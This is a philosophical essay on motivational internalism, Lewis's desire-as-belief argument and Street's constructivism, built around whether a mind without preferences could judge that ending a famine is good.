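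If so, a preferenceless mind that learned to talk about goodness from human beings could judge the famine's end good, while a world populated only by such minds would contain no moral judgements. But Jon Tresan explains why this may matter less than it seems to. Every planet orbits a star, because astronomers don't count a body as a planet unless it does. Nothing inside a planet forces it to orbit, and the same rock drifting through empty space would only need a different name. Similarly, the minds in that world could have exactly our beliefs about starvation and its badness, and they would know just as much if we declined to call those beliefs "moral judgements".

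### The amoralist

Externalists usually support their view with the example of the amoralist, a sane person who makes moral judgements but feels no motivation to act on them. He agrees that he ought to give to famine relief, but he is indifferent to doing so and buys a second car instead. If such a person is possible, strong internalism is false.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses moral words in "inverted commas". When the person says that giving to famine relief is right, he means only that people call it right. He is describing their standards without adopting them. The encyclopedia's example is an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge in a remorseful voice that he knows what he did was "wrong", because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

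Hare's reply fits the criminal well, but not everyone. Suppose an amoralist in a society that approves of slavery works out that slavery is wrong and that all his neighbours are mistaken. He can't be reporting what people around him call wrong, because they don't call slavery wrong. A mind without preferences could likewise study the arguments about how much people owe to distant strangers and reach an answer that no community had ever accepted. A defender of Hare could say that the mind is still only applying a standard, much as a wine merchant who hates wine might predict which bottles a connoisseur would praise. But the defender would then have to explain what the mind would do differently if it were really judging, without simply answering that it would be motivated.

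Smith instead denies that amoralists have fully mastered moral concepts. Critics find both replies ad hoc, since the main reason to accept them is a wish to save internalism. Svavarsdóttir adds that the burden of proof is on internalists. When someone seems to make a moral judgement without being moved, one possible explanation is that he holds an ordinary moral belief and doesn't care. Internalists want to rule this out in advance, so they need to justify doing so.

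She also explains why amoralists seem so strange. People who don't care about morality rarely bother to make moral judgements, so when we meet someone who makes one, we assume he cares at least a little. Our puzzlement should go away once we learn why he made it. For example, a historian paid to assess whether a long-dead general acted wrongly may reach a careful verdict without being moved by it.

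Ragnar Francén thinks philosophers disagree about amoralists because they have different concepts of moral judgement, some of which include motivation and some of which don't. This would explain why neither side convinces the other. If he is right, then whether the mind at the button "judges" it good that the famine ends depends partly on which concept the person asking has. Whether it prefers the famine to end does not depend on this, since a preference is a ranking, whatever we call the thought that comes with it.

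### Listlessness

Many philosophers who find the amoralist implausible accept that a person can lose motivation through depression, exhaustion or apathy and keep her moral opinions. A depressed man may believe as firmly as ever that he ought to call his lonely mother, yet feel no motivation to do it. Michael Stocker argued for this possibility in his 1979 paper *Desiring the Bad*, and in 1996 Alfred Mele used listlessness to argue against strong internalism.

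Conditional internalists can accept this, since their claim is only about people who are well. Some who think moral judgements are desire-like states can accept it too. They describe such a judgement as a disposition to act that produces felt motivation only when a person's psychology is functioning normally, just as a sound engine moves a car only when it has fuel.

Russ Shafer-Landau classifies the same cases differently. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that exhaustion, serious depression or an overwhelming contrary impulse may stop them from doing so. He calls this externalism, although Smith says much the same about depression and calls himself an internalist. The two disagree about other things, but both accept that the man in the chair can judge that he ought to ring his mother without being moved to do it.

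However, the philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that people who are actually depressed don't lose their moral motivation in the way these examples assume. The depressed man who doesn't ring may feel guilty about it, which would be strange if he didn't care. He may want to ring, but not strongly enough to make the effort of picking up the telephone.

His guilt suggests that he still has a preference too, and so would his relief if his sister rang their mother instead. He seems to lack only the energy to act on it, like Barak, the depressed partner who may still want to stay with Abby. The famine button removes this obstacle, because pressing it takes almost no effort.

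### Preferring as a kind of believing

An objector could say that the connection is closer than any of these, because desiring something just is believing it to be good, and preferring one thing to another just is being more confident that the first is good than that the second is. Judging without preferring would then be impossible, because the judgement and the preference would be the same thing.

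Lewis called this view "desire as belief" and stated it in terms of decision theory. Let A be any proposition, such as that the council builds a bypass. Let V(A) be how strongly a rational person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A is good, and let P(Å) be how confident she is of it. The view then says:

V(A) = P(Å)

Someone certain that the famine's ending is good and its continuing is not would value the ending at 1 and the continuing at 0, and would therefore prefer that it end. A mind indifferent between all outcomes would have to be equally confident that each one is good, so it couldn't judge the famine's ending to be better than its continuing.

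Lewis set out to prove that the equation can't hold for people who learn from experience. In one example, a resident thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that the council will build the bypass, and a probability of 1/2 that building it would be good. She also thinks the two are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. The equation then gives V(A) = 1/2. A reliable friend on the council then tells her, "Either they're building it or it would be a good thing, and maybe both."

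| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They build it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They build it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her friend has eliminated the last possibility, and the other three share its probability equally. The bypass is good in two of them, so P(Å) has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If desire is belief, she should now want the bypass more.

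But her desire can't have changed. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, gives the formula that Lewis uses for how much a person desires A:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)

Here each w is a complete way things might turn out, u(w) is how much she values it, and P(w | A) is how likely she thinks it is on the assumption that A is true. The formula averages over the ways in which the council might build the bypass and leaves out the rest. Her friend's news eliminated only a case in which they don't build it, so if they do build it, the chance that it is good is still 1/2. If she values a good bypass at 1 and a bad one at 0, V(A) is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 both before and after the news. After the news, the equation therefore requires 1/2 to equal 2/3.

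The equation itself implies that A and Å are independent, so the trouble doesn't come from a separate assumption. V(A) is calculated by supposing that A is true, so learning that A is true doesn't change it. If the equation holds before and after she learns this, P(Å) can't change either, which is what makes A and Å independent. After news like the friend's, they no longer are.

The bypass example uses a simpler argument than Lewis's original 1988 proof. Lewis published this simpler version in 1996, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. They add that weakening the equation to say that desire and belief are nearly equal or proportional doesn't help the defender, since the two can be made to differ greatly.

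### Ways of resisting the proof

Hájek and Pettit think the view can survive if what "good" means for a person depends on her state of mind. Suppose that when the resident says the bypass would be good, she means that she approves of it. Her friend's news changes her state of mind, so "the bypass would be good" may then express a different proposition. The old proposition has a probability of 2/3, but the new one may have the probability of 1/2 that the equation requires.

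Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because some proposition almost always has the right probability. The move also makes disagreement puzzling. If I say the bypass is good and mean that I approve of it, and you say it isn't and mean that you don't, we can both be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to discuss.

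Their idea is more natural for the word "right". Many philosophers think the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own information. When a driver hears that the bridge is closed, the right route for her changes. But the version about approval has an odd result for the mind at the button. If "good" meant "approved of by me", and approving of something involved preferring it, the mind could truthfully report that the famine's end wasn't good, though it would be describing only itself and not the starving.

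*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) distinguishes evaluative propositions from non-evaluative ones. It treats each possible world as a pair, with all the plain facts in one part and all the facts about value in the other. A person may not know which values are correct, so she can consider any set of plain facts alongside any set of values. If she regards the two as independent, learning more plain facts never changes her opinion about values, and the equation remains true for complete descriptions of the plain facts. The equation fails for the friend's news only because "they're building it or it would be good" combines a plain fact with a claim about value.

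Mixed news does connect them, but Bradley and List think that her desire may then reasonably change too. After talking to her friend, the resident is 2/3 confident that the bypass would be good. If she sees the bulldozers arrive the next day, her confidence drops back to 1/2, because their arrival is enough to make what her friend said true. On Bradley and List's view, she may reasonably want the bypass a little less as well. Lewis would answer that she values each complete outcome as she always did, so the average can't move. Bradley and List deny that how a person values complete outcomes has to stay fixed when she learns something that links facts to values. On their analysis, three claims can't all be true: that desiring a thing always matches believing it good, that learning a thing is true never changes how much one desires it, and that facts and values are sometimes correlated in a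 person's mind. Lewis gives up the first claim, but its defenders can give up either of the others instead.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue against the second claim on different grounds. Lewis took his decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, who understood desirability as the value of news. News that someone already believes has no value to her, however much she once hoped for it, so learning that A is true does change V(A). They think the simple equation fails anyway, because goodness comes in more than two levels.

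Another reply, from Byrne and Hájek (1997) in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, is to measure desire by causal decision theory, which evaluates A by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams shows that the proof still works on several versions of this proposal, and prefers to doubt that anyone could learn only something like "A or Å". Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that if desire is belief, then Å isn't independent of A in the way Lewis supposes. A person's confidence in Å would have to be her confidence that something good happens if A is true, and news only about cases where A is false could not change that confidence, just as it could not change V(A).

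Whoever wins, the proof gives the speaker little help, because it works only if the person has doubts about what is good. If the resident had been sure from the start that the bypass would be good, her friend would have told her nothing new, and V(A) and P(Å) would both have stayed at 1. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) state the general result in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. The mind at the famine button is opinionated on the relevant point, since it has no doubt that ending the famine would be good. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out that its certainty brings a preference with it.

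Broome (1991) proposes a more modest view in *Desire, belief and expectation*, which nobody has refuted. He proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be. If she thinks a new well has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 2, she desires it to degree 6. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. On this view, a mind that expected much more good from the famine's end than from its continuing would be irrational not to prefer its end.

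Irrational minds are possible, however. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that they understand desire-as-belief as a claim about what rationality requires, not about what desires are made of. A student can believe that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale without concluding that Moby Dick is a mammal. On Broome's proposal, the preferenceless mind makes a similar mistake, but it can still have the judgement. To show that such a mind is impossible, the objector needs the stronger view that the judgement and the preference are the same state. Lewis's proof is a serious obstacle to the simple form of that view.

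### Evidence from brain damage and psychopathy

Some researchers have looked for amoralists among people with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning but behave badly in daily life, which neurologists have called "acquired sociopathy". The best-known patient is a man known as EVR. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio found that he reasoned normally about social and moral problems in the laboratory, although he had made one ruinous decision after another since his injury. They studied only one man, and their questions were about imaginary situations.

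Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients of this kind are "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She takes internalism to claim that moral belief is necessarily connected to motivation, that this connection holds because of what moral beliefs are about, and that other beliefs have no such connection. She thinks the patients refute this claim, and that internalists can protect it only by adding conditions that make it trivial. The patients use moral words correctly and make much the same moral judgements as other people, but they don't reliably act on those judgements. They also lack the small change in the skin's electrical conductance that most people show when they see something emotionally charged, and Roskies takes this as evidence that they have no motivation.

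That last step is weak because a skin response measures arousal, and Lewis's cold desires involve little of it. Someone can choose the better candidate or renew her house insurance without a skin response.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine question almost everything else in the argument. They suggest that the patients may have lost moral concepts, that they may be using moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or that they are motivated by their judgements after all. These replies can't all be true of the same patient, since someone who is motivated by his moral judgements must be making some. But Roskies needs to rule out each one. Philip Gerrans and Kennett add that people whose injury has damaged their ability to run their own lives may be unable to make genuine moral judgements, which they think require agency.

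EVR was injured as an adult, so community-level internalists also have a simple answer. He learned what "wrong" means while he still cared, and he lives among people who care. The claim that a judgement needs some background of motivation is consistent with everything Saver and Damasio found.

In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested preferences directly by asking people with frontal lobe damage to choose repeatedly between pairs of things. Those with ventromedial damage were less consistent than healthy people. They were more likely, for instance, to choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. The three choices among three things can go eight ways, and two of these are circular, so someone picking at random would choose in a circle a quarter of the time. Inconsistent choices could therefore come from unstable preferences or from some arbitrary picking where a preference used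 to be. On either explanation, the damage has made the patients' rankings less orderly, but they are far from absent.

Psychopaths' indifference to morality usually goes back to childhood, so if they make real moral judgements, they are a better challenge to the idea that a person must once have cared about morality to make them. Kennett and Fine think psychopaths don't make real moral judgements, citing studies which suggest that their judgements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. But when Shaun Nichols asked members of the public, a majority said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. Their answers are evidence about how people use the word "understand", not about what goes on in a psychopath.

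Antti Kauppinen worries more generally that people interpret this research using the views it was supposed to test. An internalist who meets a patient with correct opinions and no motivation will conclude that the opinions aren't real moral judgements, while an externalist will conclude that they are. Jesse Prinz and Gunnar Björnsson try to avoid this problem by asking which theory of moral judgement best explains all the evidence, including how children learn moral rules and how emotions influence verdicts. Prinz concludes that moral judgements are dispositions to have emotions. That could be true of humans even if another kind of mind could reach the same verdicts without emotions.

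Even on Roskies's reading, none of these people comes close to having no preferences. EVR's bad decisions were attempts to get something, and a psychopath who cheats his business partner would rather keep the money than give it back. Such cases show at most that a person can judge a particular thing wrong without having the motive or preference that usually goes with that judgement. It doesn't follow that someone could make all her value judgements without having any preferences, because one judgement may be able to lack its usual preference only when others have theirs.

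## What a mind without preferences could know about value

The objector's stronger claim was that a mind without preferences couldn't even recognise values. If the mind at the famine button judges that it would be better for the famine to end than to continue, that judgement still has to be true, and the mind needs some way of finding out that it is. Whether the mind could find this out depends on what makes one outcome better than another, and metaethicists disagree about that.

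### Value as something to discover

Realists about value think that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about what is worthwhile. Street (2006) defines realism this way in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, and argues against it. She uses Hitler as an example. If he had valued peace instead of genocide, he would not have been morally depraved, so the truth about him depends partly on what he valued. But given that he valued genocide, realists think he was depraved no matter what he or anyone else thought about it. Kirwin, in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, describes value on this view as something people find in the world rather than create.

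If realists are right, the famine would be bad even if nobody minded it, so there is something for the mind to know. How it could learn this depends on the kind of realism. Naturalists think that goodness is a natural property, much as water is H2O. If goodness were whatever helps living things to flourish, for example, the mind could discover that the famine's end is better by studying nutrition, without wanting the famine to end. But it would first have to discover that this is what goodness is, which it could not learn from facts about nutrition.

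Non-naturalists think truths about value are a distinct kind of truth and don't cause anything, so no instrument could detect them. They usually look for these truths by thinking about cases, starting from convictions such as "agony is bad". If people have these convictions only because they care about things, a mind without preferences would have none of its own and would have to start from ours.

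Street thinks our judgements about value are suspect. A creature that took kinship as a reason for attack would have killed its own young, so natural selection favoured creatures that valued their offspring. Realists can say that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our judgements were true. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who were good at perceiving the truth. Street answers that it is simpler to suppose these judgements led our ancestors to leave more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true.

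This argument assumes that creatures tend to act on their value judgements, because selection works through behaviour. A mind whose judgements made no difference to what it did would have escaped this pressure, but it would still need evidence about value, just as an impartial juror still has to listen to the witnesses. If its only evidence is human testimony, it will inherit whatever is wrong with that testimony. So if Street is right, the realist has trouble explaining how anyone knows what is valuable, and a mind without preferences may not be much worse off than we are. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, points out that a realist could accept that there are truths about value we can't know. That conclusion is unpleasant, but its unpleasantness is not obviously a reason to think it false.

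Pain seems to be the realist's best example, since it is hard to believe that agony is bad only because of someone's attitude. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He should still let the leg heal because he needs to walk, but the sensation itself no longer gives him a reason to stop it. She concludes that pain is bad at least partly because the person in pain takes it to be bad. This conclusion helps the mind at the button, because the attitude that matters belongs to the starving, and the mind can find out that they hate being hungry even if it has never hated anything.

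Knowing that it would be better for the famine to end might not lead the mind to do anything about it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) suggests that knowledge about value may be neither necessary nor sufficient to settle a decision.

### Value as a matter of attitudes

According to Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value if we would value it when imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. So the end of the famine is a value if people who imagined it this way would value it. Whether they would is a fact about human psychology, and a mind without preferences could learn it by interviewing people, much as a zoologist learns what attracts bees.

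We can use the easier method of imagining the famine ending and noticing how we respond. If the mind tried this, it would notice no response, but it would be wrong to infer that the famine's end has no value. It would have to disregard its own reactions. It would also need to be careful with the word "we", which Lewis uses for the speaker and others like him. If the mind used "we" for minds of its own kind, it would correctly report that nothing is a value for them, but it would need to add that many things are values for human beings.

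According to fitting-attitude theories, "better" means "fitting to prefer". An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as a dangerous dog merits fear. A mind without preferences could know that a preference is fitting without having it. In the same way, a woman with no sense of humour might know that a joke is funny because she has studied how jokes work and can tell that this one merits a laugh.

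A fitting attitude is different from a useful one. If a tyrant threatened to prolong a famine unless people came to prefer it, the preference would be useful but not fitting. To see the difference, a mind without preferences would have to understand what it means for something to merit a preference, and "merit" is itself a value word. So fitting-attitude theories leave much of the problem unsolved. A realist will say that facts about merit hold whatever anyone feels, but then has to explain how such a mind could discover them.

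Expressivists hold that a value judgement expresses a desire or a similar attitude. If they are right, and that attitude includes a preference, a mind without preferences can't judge a famine terrible. It could say "the famine is terrible" only to pass on someone else's view, as a court interpreter says "I am innocent" for a defendant. It could still know how many people are starving and who disapproves.

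This does not mean that the mind is missing information. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard want to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and knowledge, so they could say that the famine really is terrible and that the mind fails to see it. But by their own theory, seeing this requires having the right attitude. Recognising a value then requires much the same thing as holding it, and the objector's further claim is true.

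The antiques dealer who knows that a chair is fine without caring for it is a problem for this view. An expressivist could say that the dealer has some favourable attitude toward the chair, perhaps a readiness to recommend it to customers who like that sort of thing. But that readiness seems to require only knowledge of the customers' taste. If the dealer really can judge the chair fine without favouring it in any way, simple expressivism is false.

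### Street's constructivism

Street's alternative to realism is constructivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces contemporary versions largely to Rawls, who understood moral objectivity in terms of a social point of view that everyone could accept. Street replaces this with the point of view of each individual creature. *Early Forms of Metaethical Constructivism in John Dewey's Pragmatism* (Dostie Proulx, 2016) quotes a passage in which she says that any creature has a "practical point of view" if it takes some things to be good or bad, better or worse, or required or optional. What is valuable from that point of view is whatever follows from the creature's values together with the facts. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. On her view, value came into the world when creatures evolved that valued things.

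Street states her theory in terms of reasons. In the definition that Guardo quotes, X is a reason for someone to do Y if the judgement that X is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. This scrutiny relies on what it takes to make such judgements at all. For example, a man might say that he absolutely must be home before midnight and know that the last train is the only way to get there, but insist that he has no reason to catch it. Street would say that he doesn't really judge that he must be home. If he did, it would follow that he had a reason to catch the train, even if he had never heard of it.

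In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) retells her example of two very simple organisms. One values only its survival, the other only its death, and each comes across a plant that may be poisonous. The table adds a third organism, which values nothing.

| Organism | If the plant is poisonous | If the plant is nutritious |
|---|---|---|
| Values its survival | Has a reason not to eat it | Has a reason to eat it |
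| Values its death | Has a reason to eat it | Has a reason not to eat it |
| Values nothing | Has no reason either way | Has no reason either way |

The first two organisms have these reasons whether or not they know about the poison. The third could know everything about the plant's chemistry and still have no reason to do anything, because facts give a creature reasons only in combination with something it values. Likewise, the mind at the famine button knows that pressing the button would feed people but has no reason to press it, because it doesn't value anything that pressing would achieve. According to Greif, Street accepts that a person could stop valuing things altogether and would then have no reasons. So on her theory, a mind without preferences has no standpoint from which anything is of value.

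This conclusion needs one more step, because Street means more by valuing than simply preferring. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes her explanation that valuing is more complicated than wanting a doughnut. For example, she might experience the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago as a reason to do the friend a favour now. Her example doesn't mention a ranking, but someone who feels that a starving child calls for help is already drawn to helping rather than not helping, and so ranks helping higher in at least that respect.

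A mind that considered the famine's end good but was not drawn to it would be harder to classify. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) reports that Street treats valuing something as the same as judging it valuable, and that she thinks such judgements motivate by their nature. She would therefore deny that this mind's opinion is a value judgement. If she is wrong about motivation, the opinion might be enough to give the mind a standpoint from which the famine's end is valuable.

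Walden argues that Street leaves out factors such as social norms, which can also help determine what a person has reason to do. When Walden's character Igor arrives at a museum, he joins the queue without considering whether to walk past it. He has absorbed a norm that Walden thinks is neither one of Igor's values nor part of practical reason as such. Walden compares such norms to grammar, which shapes how Igor asks for a cup of tea. But grammar doesn't give anyone a reason to want tea, so although a mind without preferences might absorb social norms, it is doubtful that they alone would give it a standpoint.

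### What it could know about other standpoints

The mind could know about other people's standpoints despite having none of its own. On Street's theory, whether someone has a reason depends on that person's values, not those of whoever is discussing it. The mind could therefore work out that the starving have reason to look for food, that an aid worker standing next to it has reason to press the button, and that the end of the famine is of great value from both their standpoints. It could even notice reasons they had missed.

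There seems to be nothing else about value for the mind to know. Constructivists like Street deny that the famine's end is valuable independently of every standpoint, so the mind isn't missing a further fact of that sort. This is awkward for an objector who hoped that a theory tying value to valuing would support the recognition claim, because the theory implies both that the mind has no values and that it could know everything there is to know about value.

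However, Street gives the same account of reasons for belief, which threatens the mind's knowledge of everything else. If a mind that values nothing has no reasons of any kind, it has no reason to believe that anybody is starving, so it is doubtful that it knows this. The best reply is that having beliefs already involves taking evidence to count in their favour. Guardo imagines a woman who refuses to draw a sceptical conclusion if it would make her severely depressed, but otherwise reasons much as we do. He thinks she is peculiar but does have beliefs, though he allows that someone who never took evidence to bear on what to conclude might have none. If so, any mind with beliefs has at least a small standpoint, which can give it reason to believe that people are starving but doesn't entail that anyone should feed them.

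### Korsgaard on what agency commits us to

Christine Korsgaard is also a constructivist, but she thinks that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly that people who reflect on what to do need reasons, and that they get them from roles and identities, such as being a parent or a doctor. A doctor could give up medicine, but she couldn't give up every identity and still have reasons to act. She needs some identity because she is a human being who has to act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that whenever the doctor treats a reason as binding, she implicitly values her own humanity, and must then value other people's humanity too.

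Guardo explains that if this is right, some moral judgements are true from every possible standpoint. Street disagrees. She thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun and has conclusive reason to do it. Walden says that on Street's view, someone who can coherently go on not caring about other people's suffering has no reason to ease it. Street has made one exception for constructivism itself, which she says follows from every standpoint. Guardo thinks she can't consistently claim even this, because people with unusual enough standards of evidence would have no reason to accept her argument for it.

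Korsgaard and Street would give different answers about Caligula at the famine button, but they may agree about a mind without preferences. Korsgaard's argument starts with someone who treats something as a reason. If the mind presses the button out of habit, or does nothing, her argument doesn't apply. If it presses because people are hungry, it treats their hunger as a reason, and Korsgaard can try to show that this commits it to valuing humanity. But a mind that presses for that reason would appear to rank feeding people above leaving them hungry, so it would have a preference. Her argument therefore gives no reason to think that a mind without preferences has values, and it suggests that such a mind isn't an agent.

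### Objections to Street

Many people will think that the mind has a reason to press the button, whatever it cares about. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* mentions a familiar complaint about constructivism. If someone could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything but didn't judge that she had any reason to, constructivism seems to imply that she might have none. Greif objects more generally that constructivism is a form of relativism, on which it makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without at least implicitly referring to somebody's standpoint.

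The complaint is that the starving people themselves give the mind a reason to press the button. A constructivist doesn't answer this by replying that we have our own reasons to care what the mind does, and that we can press the button ourselves or build a machine that makes the mind press it.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises another problem with the example of a woman who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Street would say that two judgements that directly conflict aren't real judgements, which leaves the woman without a reason to choose either dish. This seems wrong, since both are tasty and filling. For a mind without preferences, the same result is easier to accept when only its own lunch is at stake, because it doesn't care about taste or going hungry, but much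 harder to accept when other people will starve.

Greif also thinks that constructivists can't make sense of some kinds of regret. He describes a former Ku Klux Klan member who deeply regrets belonging to it. If the man knew all the relevant facts when he was a member, and none of his values at the time counted decisively against racism, then on Street's theory he had no conclusive reason to leave, and he is wrong to think now that he should have left. The same would be true of a mind that acquired preferences later. It might be horrified to remember leaving the button alone, and constructivism would imply that it had no reason at the time to press it. Greif considers the reply that regret really expresses what one values now, but regret certainly seems to be about the past.

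Two of Greif's other objections apply to a mind that once had values and lost them. In one, a smoker values his health more than cigarettes, but says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Either he is underrating his health, which is a mistake by his own standards, or he has stopped valuing it so much, which isn't. Greif argues that the theory gives no way to tell which. In the other, someone mistakenly concludes that one of her values is incorrect and gives it up. Her reasons change as a result, and after several such mistakes they may be quite different from the ones she started with. In the extreme case, she could argue herself out of every value she had, making a mistake each time, and end up with no standpoint from which she had done anything wrong.

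Greif objects that the bare idea of valuing doesn't determine how to rank conflicting values. This matters less here, because a mind that values nothing has no such conflicts. His objections to relativism and to the treatment of regret are more serious. Anyone who is sure that the mind has a reason to press the button should doubt Street's theory, but would then need another explanation of where the reason comes from.

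### Whether it would understand "better"

Most of these theories allow the mind to know that the famine's end is better, at least for the starving, but perhaps it wouldn't understand what it knew. A man colour-blind from birth can learn that people call ripe tomatoes and fire engines red. He uses the word correctly most of the time, yet he seems to lack something other people have when they use it. Smith makes a similar comparison in *The Moral Problem* when he asks whether a blind person with a reliable method of applying colour words has really mastered them. A mind that had never preferred anything might use "better" in the same way.

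Street's account of how value judgements evolved gives some support to this comparison. Street thinks our ancestors had motivational tendencies long before they could make reflective judgements. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel that another's help calls for help in return. People later gained the language to call these things good and the ability to question whether they were. If words like "good" and "better" get their meaning from such pulls, a mind that had never felt any would know the words without knowing what they are for.

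The mind would also depend on us to set its standards. A colour-blind man could use a light meter to identify red things, but someone with normal sight would have to tell him which readings count as red. The mind might likewise learn from people that deaths and pain make an outcome worse. But people disagree, for instance, about whether it is better to save a few lives now or more lives in fifty years. The mind could report such disagreements but might not know how to settle them.

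On the other hand, where a concept came from doesn't determine who can understand it. Human beings probably learned to count on their fingers, but someone born without hands can understand the number seven. The mind also has an easier task with "better" than the colour-blind man has with "red". Redness has to do with how things look, so a description leaves out what he most wants to know. But a famine is terrible because people go hungry, watch their children die and lose the lives they had hoped for, and the mind can know all of this. Unlike someone who merely repeated other people's verdicts, it could work out that a government's popular new farming policy would starve more people than it fed, explain why it was worse than the old one, and tell people that their judgements about two similar famines were inconsistent.

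A mind without preferences could probably have the concept of value without fully appreciating what it is about. Such limited understanding is fairly common. One of the hosts of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting suggests that most people sense the world is full of kinds of value they can't appreciate. A man who hears only noise when an orchestra plays may still believe that the music is beautiful. But he has presumably enjoyed something else, such as a garden or a good meal, and can suppose that music does something similar for other people. A mind that has never preferred anything has no such experience to draw on.

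The recognition claim, however, doesn't require full appreciation. If an electrician tells a colour-blind man that the left wire is red, the man knows it is red and can use this knowledge to avoid a shock. In the same way, the mind could know that the famine's end is better. Anyone who objects that this isn't real recognition would also have to deny that the colour-blind man really knows which wire is red.

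A mind that once had preferences is in a much better position, more like a woman who goes blind at forty and still knows what red looks like. The professor who lost nearly all his motivation had loved gardening and good food, and he could presumably remember looking forward to dinner. He could use that memory to understand what starving people were missing. But remembering a desire doesn't make its object seem worth wanting. Most adults can remember longing for a toy they no longer care about. The memory may also fade, as it might for someone who lost her sight at three. While it lasts, though, the professor doesn't have to rely on other people to tell him what it is like for something to matter.

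Expressivists would say that neither mind makes value judgements now, though the professor can remember having made them. On the other theories, both can know that the famine is terrible. The mind that never preferred anything would have had to learn what "terrible" means from creatures that care about what happens to them.

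## How such a mind would act and what it would be owed

Suppose the mind at the famine button knows the famine is terrible and knows how to end it. Suppose there is also a second button, which would spread the famine to the next country. If the mind ranks all outcomes as equal, decision theory permits it to press either button, both or neither. If it ranks nothing at all, no option is worse than another by its own standards. In both cases, the mind isn't malicious, since malice would mean preferring that people suffer, but nothing in its attitudes favours helping over harming.

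### What could move it

The mind might still pull its hand off a hot stove by reflex or go to work on Monday out of habit. Whoever raised or built it might also have trained it to follow a rule, such as "press any button that will feed people". It would then press the first button and leave the second alone, as a benevolent mind would. It would have followed the opposite rule just as readily if trained to.

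The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man with a similar disposition. Whenever this man sees that a radio is off, he tries to turn it on. He doesn't want music or news, and he doesn't think anything good will come of it. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, adds that the man won't press a switch he believes is wired to explosives, so he isn't merely twitching. His disposition helps explain why he turns on radios, but Quinn thinks it doesn't make doing so sensible. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is inclined to say that the man wants to turn on radios and that this gives him some reason to, though not an especially good one. But if a preference is a mental ranking, the man may not have one about radios. A mind that pressed the famine button in the same way would feed a country without having its own reason to do so.

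Quinn thinks the man's act would make sense if he believed it led to something good. Smithies thinks it would make sense only if the man were disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of the radio being on. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) finds it more plausible that either the belief or the disposition would be enough.

Quinn's answer suits the speaker best, because the mind at the button may already believe that ending the famine would be good. Smithies objects that beliefs about value can't provide reasons for action, because an unjustified belief justifies nothing and a justified one only passes on the reasons that support it. Chalmers replies that a similar argument would undermine justified beliefs about mathematics, and that philosophers have familiar ways of answering it, such as holding that some beliefs need no further support. His reply seems right. A woman who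 gives blood because she believes, on good evidence, that it saves lives has a reason to give it even if she feels nothing at the thought.

But the mind's belief about what is good has to guide what it does. Suppose it learns that the food the button delivers is poisoned. If it presses anyway, the belief didn't affect its choice, and it resembles the radio man. If it stops, and in general presses only when it judges that pressing would do more good, its judgement governs its choices just as a preference would. The speaker could say that it is only obeying the rule "do what you judge best", but then, like the clerk who pays pensions, it isn't acting for anyone's sake.

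### Virtue, blame and advice

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but helps him instead. Smithies cites Nomy Arpaly's argument that Huck acts rationally and morally. Unlike Huck, who prefers the right act despite judging it wrong, the mind at the button judges correctly but has no preference. Most readers admire Huck, which suggests that people give moral credit more for what someone cares about than for correct opinions.

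If virtues are dispositions of the will, as Foot thought, a mind without preferences could hardly have any. A broader definition, which counts any trait that reliably does good as a virtue, would make a mind trained on the right rule virtuous, but it would also make a smoke alarm virtuous.

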